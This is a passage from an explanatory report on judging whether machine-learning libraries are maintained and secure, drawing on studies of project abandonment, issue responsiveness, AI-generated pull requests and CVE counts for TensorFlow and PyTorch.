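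Findings on scientific software are more encouraging. In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) used language models to identify 18,247 scientific projects in public repositories. They counted a project as abandoned if it had no commits in the last six months of their data. Over a 15-year window, the projects stayed active for an average of 6.44 years. Mathematics projects had the longest average, at 7.91 years, and computer science projects had the shortest, at 5.74 years.

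The researchers then compared these projects with 36,494 non-scientific ones that had similar numbers of commits and authors and had started at about the same time. The scientific projects had about an 8% lower risk of abandonment. The difference is small, but it contradicts the common belief that researchers drop their software after publishing a paper.

The results are relevant to machine learning, since more than a quarter of the scientific projects also appear in Papers with Code, a catalogue of machine-learning research and its software. The robustness tools fared much worse, probably in large part because of how the researchers chose the scientific projects. To enter the sample, a project needed more than 300 commits, at least three authors and over six consecutive months of activity. Only 11 of the 28 robustness tools have that many commits and contributors. Code written for a single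 publication, the most fragile kind in the scientific sample, lasted an average of 3.94 years. That is much closer to the robustness tools, 20 of which have an accompanying research paper.

The scientific sample also included only projects with a commit after November 2018. A project that began in early 2010 therefore had to last more than eight years to be included, which pushes the averages up. This may also help explain why newer projects in the study had a much higher risk of abandonment, since older projects that ended early were missing from the comparison. The researchers suggest a change in open-source culture as the explanation.

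### Inactive projects that start again

An inactivity threshold can count a project as abandoned when it has only paused. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) re-examined the collection of scientific projects to see how much the choice of threshold matters. The number of projects counted as abandoned fell from 18,030 with a threshold of one month to 8,010 with a threshold of 36 months.

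The one-month figure of 18,030 is hard to believe. It includes every project in the collection with usable dates, so it would mean that none of them had a commit in the previous month. The most likely explanation is a mismatch of dates. The commit data end in mid-May 2023, but the researchers seem to have measured inactivity from about August 2023. By then, even a project with daily commits would appear to have been inactive for more than two months.

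The six-month threshold is a fairer starting point. It produced 11,631 abandoned projects in the original study and 12,570 when the researchers applied it again seven or eight weeks later. Moving to 36 months cuts either count by about a third. That is a smaller drop than in the published comparison, but still large for a choice that researchers often make by convention.

The researchers then identified 2,984 projects that had seemed abandoned but later had new commits. Seventy-five students examined 750 of them, reading commit messages, issues and READMEs to work out why each had stopped and what happened next. They found no real gap in 101 cases and could not determine the cause in 341 (52.5%) of the other 649. The most common known cause was that the project had reached a milestone or a stable release (156 projects). In 91 projects the maintainer had left or burned out, and in only 29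 had the developers finished the paper or thesis behind the software.

These proportions describe only projects that became active again. If a maintainer left and nobody made another commit, the project could not enter the sample, so maintainer departures are probably more common among inactive projects as a whole. The sample also favoured well-known software, with a median of 170 GitHub stars per project, compared with 9 for all the abandoned projects in the collection.

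Many of the revivals did not last. About 28% of the 750 projects had a sustained recovery, which the researchers defined as more than 100 commits after the gap and continuing activity. Another 32% recovered and then declined again. A further 11.5% barely revived; 14 projects had only automated commits after the gap, and 72 had five commits or fewer before they stopped again. A developer who checks only the date of the last commit could mistake any of these for a maintained project.

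The length of a gap in activity gives some indication of whether a project will recover. Projects with a sustained recovery had been inactive for a median of 3 months, compared with 6 months for those that declined again and 9 months for those that never really recovered. However, 36 projects returned after much longer gaps, with a median of 16.5 months, and were still active in April 2025. A gap of six months or more is a good reason to look closer at a library, but it isn't enough to determine whether the library will stay maintained.

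### Using two years of history instead of one date

A project's recent history should reveal more than the date of its last commit does. Coelho and colleagues tested this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. They trained it on 1,002 of the most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these, 754 had published a release in the previous month, and the owners of the other 248 had archived them or declared them unmaintained.

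The researchers recorded 13 measures for each project, including commits, closed issues and new contributors, in three-month steps over the two years up to its last commit. The most informative measure was the number of commits in the final three months, followed by the longest gap between commits in the same period. Recent activity is therefore a better guide than older activity, at least for sorting projects by their present state.

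In November 2017 the researchers ran the classifier on the 5,783 popular projects that they had not used for training. It labelled 2,856 of them, almost half, as unmaintained. About five months later they asked some of the owners whether the label was right. They had usable answers for 129 projects, including 21 whose documentation already gave the answer. They counted 103 of the labels as correct, a precision of 80%. The classifier also identified 108 of the 112 projects whose READMEs declared them unmaintained, a recall of 96%.

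The classifier's precision depends on what "unmaintained" means. In 54 of the 103 correct cases, the owners considered the project finished and planned only to fix important bugs. Coelho and colleagues count these projects as unmaintained, though they accept that they may be less risky than deprecated ones. Many users would be content with a library whose owner still fixes important bugs. If these finished projects are counted as errors, the classifier was right in 49 of 129 cases, or 38%.

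The survey also shows that recent commits can be misleading. Of the 103 projects, 77 had a commit within the previous year, and half of those had one within the previous 81 days. A one-year threshold would have classed all 77 as active, although their owners described them as finished, stalled or deprecated.

The same researchers took 2,927 projects that the classifier rated as active in November 2017 and reran it on new data over the following year. By November 2018, it rated 468 of them, or 16%, as unmaintained. NumPy and the plotting library matplotlib kept the highest possible activity score throughout. The researchers did not survey owners again to check these ratings, so the 16% probably includes projects that were finished rather than abandoned. The figure also covers popular software of all kinds and is several years old.

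A loss of 16% a year compounds across a project's dependencies. If a project has ten dependencies, and each independently has an 84% chance of still being rated active after a year, the chance that all ten will still be rated active is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. *Analyzing Maintenance Activities of Software Libraries* (Tsakpinis, 2023) nevertheless proposes marking a library as suspicious if any of its direct or transitive dependencies shows signs of poor maintenance. The reasoning is sound, since a vulnerability deep in the tree can be as dangerous as one in the library itself. But machine-learning libraries have such wide dependency trees that the rule would flag nearly all of them unless it could distinguish finished libraries from neglected ones.

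### Finished libraries and changing frameworks

Tsakpinis divides libraries into four states: active, feature complete, dormant and inactive. Development of a dormant library has paused for a time, while a feature-complete library already does everything its developers intended. An example of a feature-complete library is escape-string-regexp, a tiny npm package that prepares text for use in a search pattern. A threshold based on the last commit wrongly flags such libraries. Tsakpinis thinks users can safely keep them because they usually have a community that would act if someone found a vulnerability.

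Owners describe their finished projects in similar terms. One told Coelho and colleagues, "I still fix bugs on the rare occasion they are reported."

A finished library can go without updates as long as the software around it stays the same. A function that edits text relies on basic JavaScript features that rarely change. A machine-learning library usually has to keep up with a framework that changes much faster. PyTorch puts out a release every two months, so a library that reaches the 180-day threshold without an update has missed about three releases. Many framework releases will not break the library, but it needs an update after any that does.

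There is some evidence that maintainers spend time on this kind of adaptation. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the issues and pull requests of the 28 robustness tools for words linked to maintenance. They found 320 matches for "API", the set of functions through which programs call a library, and 104 for "deprecation", the phasing out of old functions. They read a sample of 120 matches for all their search words, and 118 concerned maintenance. The search covered only words the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure what share of all the work went into compatibility.

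*Beyond the Grave*, by Malviya Thakur and colleagues, found that the most common identifiable trigger for reviving a project was technical, such as a change in a dependency or platform that forced someone to return to the code. Technical triggers accounted for 125 of the 750 revived projects, more than twice as many as new contributors did. Software can therefore need attention again even when nothing is wrong with its own design.

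How long a finished library keeps working without updates depends on what it does. One that calculates accuracy scores from plain lists of numbers may work for years, while one that adds its own GPU operations to PyTorch may fail at the next major change to PyTorch or CUDA. For the second kind, compatibility with the framework version the developer plans to use is a more useful signal than the number of days since the last commit.

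A developer can check this by installing the library and the framework together and running the library's tests. Passing tests show that the library works now, but not that anyone will fix it if it breaks later. To judge that, the developer can check how long the maintainers took to publish a compatible release after the last framework change that broke the library. The studies above did not test this delay as a predictor, but it has an advantage over a commit count because trivial commits cannot improve it.

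### Commits by bots and coding agents

Commit counts were a reasonable proxy for human attention when people wrote nearly every commit, but bots weakened that link years ago. Many repositories use a bot that checks for new versions of dependencies and proposes updates. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur and colleagues cite earlier research in which such bots increased the share of pull requests that maintainers accepted, but bot activity was not associated with a lasting return of human contributors.

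Only 14 of their 750 revived projects, about 2%, had nothing but bot commits after the gap. That figure is probably out of date, because the commit records end in October 2024 and the researchers warn that false revivals may have become more common as more projects adopt bots. Their sample of well-known projects may also understate the problem, since they expect false revivals to be more common among obscure projects.

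Coding agents are harder to count than bots. Researchers can filter out a bot because it usually commits under its own account, but an agent may use the account of the developer who runs it, which makes its commits look like that person's. None of the studies in this section counts agents' commits separately, and even the 2026 study of robustness tools treats any commit in the last 180 days as a sign of activity.

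The pull requests that Singla and colleagues examined show that agents already propose changes to popular repositories, but they don't show what share of a typical library's commits now comes from agents.

Coding agents probably make the volume of commits less informative. One person with an agent can produce in a day what once took a small team a month. Coelho and colleagues trained their classifier on project activity from 2017, when steady commits nearly always meant steady human effort. Someone would need to retrain and retest it before trusting it on projects that use agents heavily. Commits have also become easier to fake, because an owner who wants a neglected library to look active can have an agent produce plausible changes every week.

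But agents could also keep some libraries going for longer. Much of the work on a small machine-learning library is routine adaptation to new versions of its framework, which a maintainer with little spare time may manage with an agent's help. In that case the commits are real maintenance, even if an agent wrote them. The library still needs a person who reviews the changes and has the right to publish a release.

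The content of recent commits is more informative than their number. One commit that adapts the library to the current PyTorch, followed by a release on PyPI, is much better evidence that someone will fix the next serious flaw than fifty commits that reformat comments. It shows that someone noticed the framework had changed and delivered the fix to users.

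## What does the issue tracker reveal about how a library's maintainers respond?

A library's issue tracker can show whether its maintainers help people who have trouble with it, while its commits show only what they have changed. The tracker is the part of a GitHub repository where anyone can report a bug, ask a question or request a feature. Each entry, called an issue, stays open until a maintainer, the person who reported it or a bot closes it. Pull requests, which propose specific changes to the code, have a similar history. Maintainers review them, then merge or close them.

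A developer can learn a lot about how a library's maintainers respond by reading a few discussions in its issue tracker. Summary figures for the whole tracker are quicker to compare, but they can make a neglected library look well maintained.

### What the usual figures measure

Time to first response is the wait between a report and the first reply. Many repositories have bots that thank the reporter or add a label within seconds, so a figure that includes them may only measure how fast the bots reply. For pull requests, Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests*, counted the first comment, review or decision by a maintainer other than the person who submitted the change. They identified maintainers by actions that need special rights, such as merging a change. To exclude bots, they used existing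 lists, looked for account names ending in "bot" and inspected unusually fast or active accounts by hand.

The data came from 20 large projects, including PyTorch and PaddlePaddle. Contributors whose earlier pull requests had mostly succeeded tended to get faster replies. If the same is true of issues, a newcomer will wait longer than the project's average suggests.

Time to close is how long an issue stays open after someone reports it. It depends heavily on the kind of issue, since a question about installation may take minutes and a memory error in GPU code may take months. It also depends on whether the project runs a stale bot, as many do. These bots close issues after a set period without activity, usually after posting a warning, even if the bug hasn't been fixed.

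The closure rate is the share of all issues that are closed, and the backlog is the number still open. A stale bot improves both by automatically closing inactive issues. The backlog also grows with a library's popularity, because more users report more problems, so a small backlog may only mean that the library has few users.

### Issues that are still open

The time it takes to close an issue is unknown while the issue is still open, which is another case of censoring. Researchers often leave open issues out, which makes maintainers look faster at closing issues than they are.

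Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?*, studied 24,953 issues from 576 repositories. These hold the code behind papers from leading AI conferences, and universities own most of them, so they are closer to research code than to maintained libraries. The paper's summary gives 67.5% of issues as closed and 50% as closed within four days. But the detailed results show that the four-day median covers only the 16,851 closed issues. The share of all issues that closed that quickly is therefore much smaller:

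16,851 ÷ 2 ≈ 8,426 issues closed within four days

8,426 ÷ 24,953 ≈ 34% of all issues

About a third of the issues closed within four days, another third closed later, and the rest were still open. Waiting longer would barely change the share closed within four days, because any issue already open for longer than that can no longer count toward it. Estimating the typical wait for all the issues would require a survival analysis that includes the open ones.

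Some closed issues took far longer than the median. The mean time to close was 47 days, nearly 12 times the median, and the slowest issue took more than two years. Many of the issues that closed quickly were probably simple. In a random sample of 384 issues, 20% were about unclear instructions, which a maintainer can often settle with one reply.

The people who reported the problems closed 40% of the closed issues themselves. Yang and colleagues infer that the discussion had led these people to a solution. That is probably true of many, but others may have solved the problem alone or given up. Of all issues, 11.8% attracted no interest from anyone except the person who opened them.

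Closure rates and times are also a poor guide to how many people contribute to a repository. The 63 company-owned repositories had an average of 41 contributors, compared with about two for the academic ones. Yet the average closure rate was 58% for company repositories and 57% for academic ones, and the average time to close was 48 and 45 days, respectively. The company repositories also received over ten times as many issues each, so their larger teams had far more to do.

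### Closed issues and fixed bugs

An issue can be closed without the bug being fixed. In *What About Our Bug?*, Saeidi, Thoma and colleagues (2025) distinguished closed issues from fixed bugs in the 500 npm packages that other packages depend on most. For each bug report, they asked whether the maintainers had dealt with the problem and who was responsible for it. Maintainers counted as responsive if there was evidence that they had dealt with the problem, such as a merged pull request, a commit or a maintainer's comment, even when the user had caused it.

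When an unfixed report came from a user misusing or misunderstanding the package, the researchers counted it neither for nor against the maintainers. When the fault lay in the package or one of its dependencies, they counted the maintainers as unresponsive. They did the same when no maintainer had commented, because they could not tell who was responsible.

Seven people first applied these rules by hand to 1,729 closed reports from 83 of the packages, dated August 2017 to August 2020. After they removed duplicates and reports too complicated to judge, 1,618 remained. The maintainers had been responsive in 90% of them and unresponsive in 5%. The other 5% described unfixed problems that users had caused themselves.

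Llama 3, a language model, then sorted 30,340 bug reports from the 500 packages, using data up to January 2025. In the median package, maintainers were responsive to 70% of reports. This share varied widely even among npm's most important packages, from 55% to 89% for the middle half. Maintainers were unresponsive to 34% of all the reports, compared with 5% of the hand-checked set.

Saeidi and colleagues attribute the gap to the many less active packages in the larger set. This is plausible, but there are at least two other possible reasons. The hand-checked reports all carried a "bug" label, which a maintainer had usually added, so somebody had already paid attention to them. The model also made mistakes. When the researchers tested it on the hand-checked reports, only 46% of those it marked as unresponsive were. The 46% is low partly because unfixed bugs were so rare in the test, so it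 doesn't mean that over half of the model's labels in the larger set are wrong, but it does make the 70% a rough estimate.

Both sets also exclude open issues. In the data behind the hand-checked sample, 586 of the 4,061 issues with a bug label (14%) were still open. The study therefore measures how often maintainers had dealt with the bug in a closed report. A newly reported bug is probably less likely to be fixed than that rate suggests.

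Two of the researchers read the 87 unresponsive reports in the hand-checked set to find out why the bugs were not fixed. The most common reason, in 34 cases, was that the reporter had not used the project's template for bug reports. In 13 cases a dependency had to be fixed first, and in 12 the maintainers had begun to investigate and then stopped. Only five reports had closed without comment, and only one because the package was no longer maintained. An unfixed bug is therefore weak evidence of neglect until someone checks why it was not fixed. The reason also affects what users can do, since they can rewrite a report to fit the template but can't easily fix a bug in somebody else's dependency.

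A lack of comments can also make maintainers look less responsive than they are. No maintainer had commented on 103 of the hand-checked reports, but maintainers had fixed the bug in 58 of those. A measure based on first responses would count all 103 as ignored.

### What is known about machine-learning libraries

The npm results may not carry over to machine learning, where a bug can depend on a particular graphics card or driver that the maintainers don't have. *Software issues report for bug fixing process* (Adekunle, Dong and Yang, 2023) provides the most direct comparison, using 16,921 issues collected from six libraries between February 2018 and February 2023. The libraries were TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn (for methods other than deep learning), Keras (a simpler interface for building neural networks), and two older frameworks, Caffe and Theano.

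| Library | Issues closed | Mean wait for first response | Mean time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 73% | 2.3 days | 63 days |
| scikit-learn | 74% | 9.0 days | 185 days |
| PyTorch | 63% | 16.5 days | 270 days |
| Caffe | 75% | 35.6 days | 535 days |
| Theano | 78% | 47.1 days | 663 days |
| Keras | 91% | 60.7 days | 297 days |

These averages include issues that were still open or unanswered, for which the researchers counted the days up to the date they collected the data. This is better than leaving those issues out, but it understates the final wait.

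Closure rate is a poor way to rank the libraries. Theano closed a larger share of its issues than PyTorch, although one Theano label was for issues "closed as we stop development". Keras had the highest closure rate but also the longest wait for a first response. The kinds of issues each library receives may partly explain the closure rates. About 44% of Keras issues were labeled as support requests, which are usually easier to close, while the most common label in scikit-learn was for bugs.

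TensorFlow looks best on both measures of time, but most of its closed issues carried the label "awaiting response". A maintainer typically adds such a label after asking the reporter for more information, and the issue eventually closes if no answer comes. The reporter may have solved the problem, lost interest or found the request too much work, and the label doesn't show which. Adekunle and colleagues do not mention excluding bots when they measured first responses, so automatic replies may account for some of TensorFlow's speed.

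They also tried to separate resolved issues from merely closed ones, and found that most closed issues in scikit-learn and Keras had been resolved. But they counted a closed issue as resolved if it had no "stale" or "stalled" label, so every closed issue would count as resolved in a project that never uses those labels. They had to leave PyTorch out of this comparison because it had no labels for an issue's status.

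Closing issues quickly isn't necessarily a sign of care. In PyTorch, closed issues with a priority label took an average of 125 days to close, compared with 82 days for the rest. In scikit-learn, the averages were 117 and 63 days. Important problems are often harder and need more discussion, so maintainers who spend their time on them can have slower averages than those who answer easy questions.

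The data include between 2,513 and 3,396 issues from each of the six libraries. That range is surprisingly narrow for projects of such different sizes, so the data probably cover only part of the record for the busiest ones. The figures are also nearly four years old, so they are better used as examples of how the measures behave than as a current ranking.

### How AI has changed the numbers

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the issues of five open-source coding agents and two older developer tools from March 2025 to February 2026. OpenCode, one of the agents, received 8,621 issues in about nine months and closed 54.0% of them, with a median time to close of 0.82 days. Google's agent, Gemini CLI, took a median of 10.84 days but closed 81.8% of its issues.

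OpenCode's maintainers look 13 times as fast on the medians alone, but the faster half of their closed issues makes up only 27% of all the issues they received. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that the maintainers deal quickly with the easiest issues and put off the rest. The share of issues closed, 54.0%, may understate how many the maintainers will eventually close, because 3,103 issues arrived in January 2026, a few weeks at most before the data ended.

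An issue backlog can shrink without much repair work. In December 2025, maintainers and bots for Microsoft's code editor VS Code sharply reduced its backlog by closing 5,951 issues in an end-of-year clean-up of old reports. That reduction doesn't measure how many bugs they had fixed.

A backlog is more informative when compared with how quickly a project closes issues. Of the issues received during the study, 4,278 were still open at the end for VS Code and 3,965 for OpenCode. VS Code had closed about 102 issues a day, so at that rate it would need six weeks to clear its backlog if no new issues arrived. OpenCode had closed about 17 a day and would need nearly eight months.

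None of this shows how many of the reports were written by AI. OpenCode was new and popular, and it published 18 releases a week, which would bring in many reports even if people had written them all. The evidence that AI has added to maintainers' work is stronger for pull requests.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 294 widely used projects. The researchers projected trends from 2023 and 2024 into 2025, when AI coding tools had become routine, and compared the projection with what happened. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected, or about 520 more a week across all of them. Among people who contributed to a project only once, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged fell from roughly half to two-fifths, 18% lower than expected. The researchers could not see who had used AI, so other changes in 2025 may have contributed.

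Their results for issues are less clear. The number of issues was 8.1% lower than expected, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and the completion rate was 3.4% lower. A placebo test that applied the same method to January 2024, before the supposed change, also showed effects on issues, so issue activity was already departing from its earlier trend.

Maintainers have begun to mark the worst contributions as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with such terms in their titles or labels. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from five or fewer in early 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using pretrained models, received 454 of them, a quarter of the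 total, from 298 people.

The true number is higher, because many maintainers close such work without labelling it. But the labels depend on the maintainers' judgement. In 117 cases the stated reason was essentially that the work looked like AI, and an inexperienced person's honest attempt may look similar.

Of these pull requests, 97.9% closed unmerged, after a median of about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about nine in ten, and bots or the people who opened them closed the rest. These quick rejections can distort a library's response figures. If 60 of its 100 pull requests are slop and the maintainers reject each one within hours, the median time to close will be a few hours, however long the other 40 stay open.

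Even a quick rejection takes time. Afroz and colleagues quote an open-source practitioner who said of generated contributions that "rejecting them takes more time than just writing the code". False security reports take up especially large amounts of time because maintainers investigate them before rejecting them. Maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl stopped offering rewards for reported vulnerabilities in January 2026, after the share of valid reports had dropped from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

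Projects are adopting stricter rules for submissions. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without review, and only 34% were likely to bring in more people to sort submissions. If a library closes a newcomer's pull request without comment, its maintainers may therefore be short of time rather than uninterested in outside help.

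Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, compared the rules of 67 projects and communities. Forty mainly accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure and human responsibility, while 14 leaned towards a ban. PyTorch requires every pull request to address an agreed issue. The computer-vision library Kornia asks contributors who change how it works to paste in the results of their own tests. Maintainers complained about AI-written issues, which can be long and plausible but lack the details needed to find the bug. Developers of the Zig programming language objected to a GitHub feature that expanded a simple bug description into several paragraphs and added false information.

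AI can also write the replies. Saeidi and colleagues recommend that maintainers use language models to sort issues and ask reporters for missing details. This may help users get a fix sooner, but it makes a fast first response even weaker evidence that a person has read the report.

### Does responsiveness predict reliability or survival?

None of the studies cited here tests whether libraries with responsive maintainers later have fewer failures or stay maintained longer. Among machine-learning robustness tools, those still active had closed more issues than the inactive ones, but activity and issue closure were measured over overlapping periods, so the difference may have other explanations. R developers were more likely to adopt a package whose maintainers answered quickly, but adoption doesn't measure how well the package worked for them.

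Quick replies may help a library survive by keeping its contributors. Khatoonabadi and colleagues cite earlier research that found a link between the first response to a pull request and whether its author contributed again. A library that keeps its contributors has more people who could take over when a maintainer leaves. But none of these studies tested whether quick replies help libraries survive in this way, and having more users may lead to both faster replies and more contributors.

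A record of fixed bugs shows more directly than a commit count whether maintainers repair problems. If they fixed eight of the last ten confirmed bugs, a developer need only assume that the same people will keep behaving the same way. A developer who counts commits must also assume that the activity will lead to repairs.

### Checking recent bugs by hand

A developer can make this check in about an hour. The sample should include both open and closed issues, because choosing only closed ones would repeat the mistake behind the four-day median. Issues opened three to twelve months ago work well, because maintainers have had time to act and the results are still recent.

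Where a library uses a "bug" label, the developer can filter by it. Many smaller projects don't label anything; in the study of AI research repositories, only 7.8% used labels at all. There, the developer can go through the issues in order and pick out reports of crashes or wrong results that a maintainer or a second user has confirmed. For each of about ten bugs, the useful questions are:

- Did a maintainer reply, and did the reply deal with the actual problem?
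- Is there a merged pull request or commit that fixes it?
- Has a release since then included the fix, so that pip will install it?
- If there is no fix, what reason did the maintainers give?
- Who closed the issue: a maintainer, the reporter or a bot?

Ten bugs give only a rough estimate of how often maintainers fix bugs. If they fixed seven of the ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A sample this small can distinguish a fix rate of 90% from one of 20%, but not 70% from 80%.

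It also helps to choose bugs like those that would hurt the project most. A team that trains models on AMD graphics chips should look at reports from other AMD users, since a library may fix problems on NVIDIA chips within days and leave those on other chips open for months. Reports of silently wrong results are especially important to check. Security flaws need a separate check, since maintainers often discuss them in private until a fix is ready.

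## Is a library with many known vulnerabilities less safe?

The number of published vulnerabilities (CVEs) is one of the easiest security signals to look up. The tracking site stack.watch lists 432 for TensorFlow since 2019 and 22 for PyTorch, but this gap is poor evidence that PyTorch is safer. A library's count depends on how many flaws it has, how hard people have searched for them, what its maintainers accept as a vulnerability, and who else can add entries to the CVE catalogue.

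### How a flaw becomes an alert

Ideally, a person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, so that attackers don't hear of it before a fix exists. The maintainers check the report, then write and release a fix. They then publish a security advisory, and an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers assigns one to the flaw. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity score and links to the fix. Other databases copy these records, and a scanner compares them with the packages and versions in a developer's project and alerts the developer to any match.

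CVE-2026-24747 went through most of these steps. It affects PyTorch's restricted mode for loading model files, which developers turn on with "weights_only=True". According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, loading a maliciously crafted file in this mode could corrupt memory and possibly let an attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. Alexander Lent, who looked into it for Fedora Linux, commented in Red Hat Bugzilla that the commit and bug number in the NVD seemed unrelated to the flaw. Lent had to find the real fix by hand.

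The flaw also has more than one entry in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) is a copy of GitHub's advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) comes from a database of Python advisories and lists the flaw under "torch", the name pip uses. In July the same Python database added another entry under "pytorch", also titled *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026).

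A tool that counts entries will count some flaws more than once. Corgea, which sells a scanner, lists 45 vulnerabilities for PyTorch, but these have only 32 different CVE numbers. PyTorch thus has 22, 32 or 45 known vulnerabilities, depending on the list and how its entries are counted.

### What the severity score measures

Most advisories carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable program is:

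Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A measure harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can change data) and availability. Each is 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four values cover where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs and whether a victim must act. They are larger when an attack is easier.

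For CVE-2026-24747, all three kinds of harm are high, so the impact is 5.87. The attack works over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77) and needs no account (0.85), but a victim must load the file (0.62). These values give an exploitability of 2.84. Impact and exploitability add up to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8 and counts as "high".

Someone has to judge each of these values. If the scorer had classed the attack as local, because the victim opens the file on their own computer, the score would have been 7.8. Corgea lists one PyTorch crash, CVE-2025-2953, twice, with scores of 3.3 and 5.5. Rating the harm to availability as high instead of low is enough to raise the score from 3.3 to 5.5. OSV's *PyTorch susceptible to local Denial of Service* (2025) also gives this flaw a score of 1.9 under CVSS 4, a newer version of the scoring system.

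The severity score estimates how bad a flaw could be for a typical user. It doesn't account for whether a particular project calls the faulty function or whether attackers have shown interest in it. Abdullahi (2026) therefore argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams should also use data on exploitation, on which of their systems are exposed, and on the likely effect on the business.

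### Why TensorFlow's list is so long

Researchers who searched PyTorch's own records found many flaws without CVEs. For *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues (2023) needed examples of past flaws to guide a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it unusual inputs. They used 278 of the 407 security advisories that TensorFlow's maintainers had published. PyTorch had only four CVEs, so they searched its issue tracker.

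The researchers searched for terms that included "integer overflow" and "memory leak", but also "slow" and "wrong result", and found 1,739 matching issues. They read these and kept 98 after removing irrelevant ones, such as documentation requests, installation problems and bugs specific to one operating system.

The 278 and the 98 are not directly comparable, because TensorFlow's maintainers had accepted the 278 as vulnerabilities, while the researchers selected the 98 themselves. Their search terms were so broad that some of the 98 may be ordinary bugs. Still, PyTorch clearly had far more flaws of the kind for which TensorFlow published advisories than the four that received CVEs.

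The finished fuzzer, Orion, reported another 135 vulnerabilities in then-recent versions of the two libraries. Their developers confirmed 76, of which 69 were new. TensorFlow still had undiscovered flaws after 407 advisories. One typical test crashed the program by giving a TensorFlow function two arrays with different numbers of dimensions.

Two other studies compared the libraries by different methods. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, covered TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and OpenCV, a library for computer vision. They combined official CVEs with flaws that they identified in code changes, for a total of 3,049. The study of 596 flaws by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, described earlier, drew on 4,152 commits. TensorFlow's lead over PyTorch shrinks greatly when researchers look beyond CVEs:

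| What the researchers counted | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs, to January 2023 | 407 | 1 | 407 to 1 |
| CVEs and flaws in code changes, to January 2023 | 2,154 | 217 | 10 to 1 |
| Flaws in commits, to September 2021 | 250 | 75 | 3 to 1 |
| Advisories for TensorFlow, issues for PyTorch, 2023 | 278 | 98 | 3 to 1 |

Even the ratio of 10 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference. Lai and colleagues refined their search terms by checking how many of TensorFlow's advisories they caught, so the terms may suit the way TensorFlow's developers describe flaws. TensorFlow was also the only one of the five projects with its own list of security advisories. Keras and Caffe had no CVEs, but the researchers found 45 flaws in one and 70 in the other. If a library has no security process, a lack of recorded vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody recorded them.

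### The kinds of flaw that researchers found

The older studies are more useful for the kinds of flaw they describe than for their totals. Mistakes with data types, such as using a number format with too small a range, were the most common root cause, accounting for 213 of the 596 flaws (36%). Of the 86 memory leaks (failures to release memory a program has finished with), 65 were in NumPy, where developers manage memory by hand in C.

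Lai and colleagues attributed 950 of the 3,049 flaws they studied to poor control of resources such as memory and arrays. This was the largest group they described. Often a function failed to check an array's shape before using it. Another 112 flaws came from code that runs many calculations in parallel. About 9% of the flaws did not fit well into the standard list of software weaknesses.

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 854 machine-learning repositories and found the most vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, OpenCV and Notebook, a tool for running code in a web browser. The most common types were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or stop responding. All three projects are very widely used, so popularity may explain much of the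 ranking.

Most of these flaws need an unusual input to one particular function. How dangerous they are depends on whether an attacker can supply that input, and projects make different assumptions about what an attacker can do.

### What maintainers accept as a vulnerability

Under TensorFlow's security policy, a model is a program, so running a stranger's model is equivalent to running a stranger's code. The maintainers count a memory error as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. They don't count a model using up a server's resources and bringing it down. They ask people who report memory errors in models to demonstrate an attack on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

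Many of TensorFlow's older CVEs would probably fail this test. One from 2022 describes a function that crashes when its input is not a matrix. To exploit it, an attacker would usually need to choose which functions the model calls, and anyone with that much control can already run code.

The number of new TensorFlow CVEs has fallen sharply, while PyTorch's has risen. These are stack.watch's figures for complete years:

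| Year | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 0 |
| 2020 | 35 | 0 |
| 2021 | 201 | 0 |
| 2022 | 164 | 1 |
| 2023 | 22 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 16 |

A developer comparing annual vulnerability counts would have thought PyTorch far safer than TensorFlow in 2021, and the reverse in 2025. The decline in TensorFlow's count may reflect a stricter policy, fewer remaining flaws of the kind that fuzzers find easily, or a shift of researchers' attention to PyTorch. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they are incomplete. Cybersecurity Help's *Known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow TensorFlow* includes a flaw from February 2026, but stack.watch lists none for that year.

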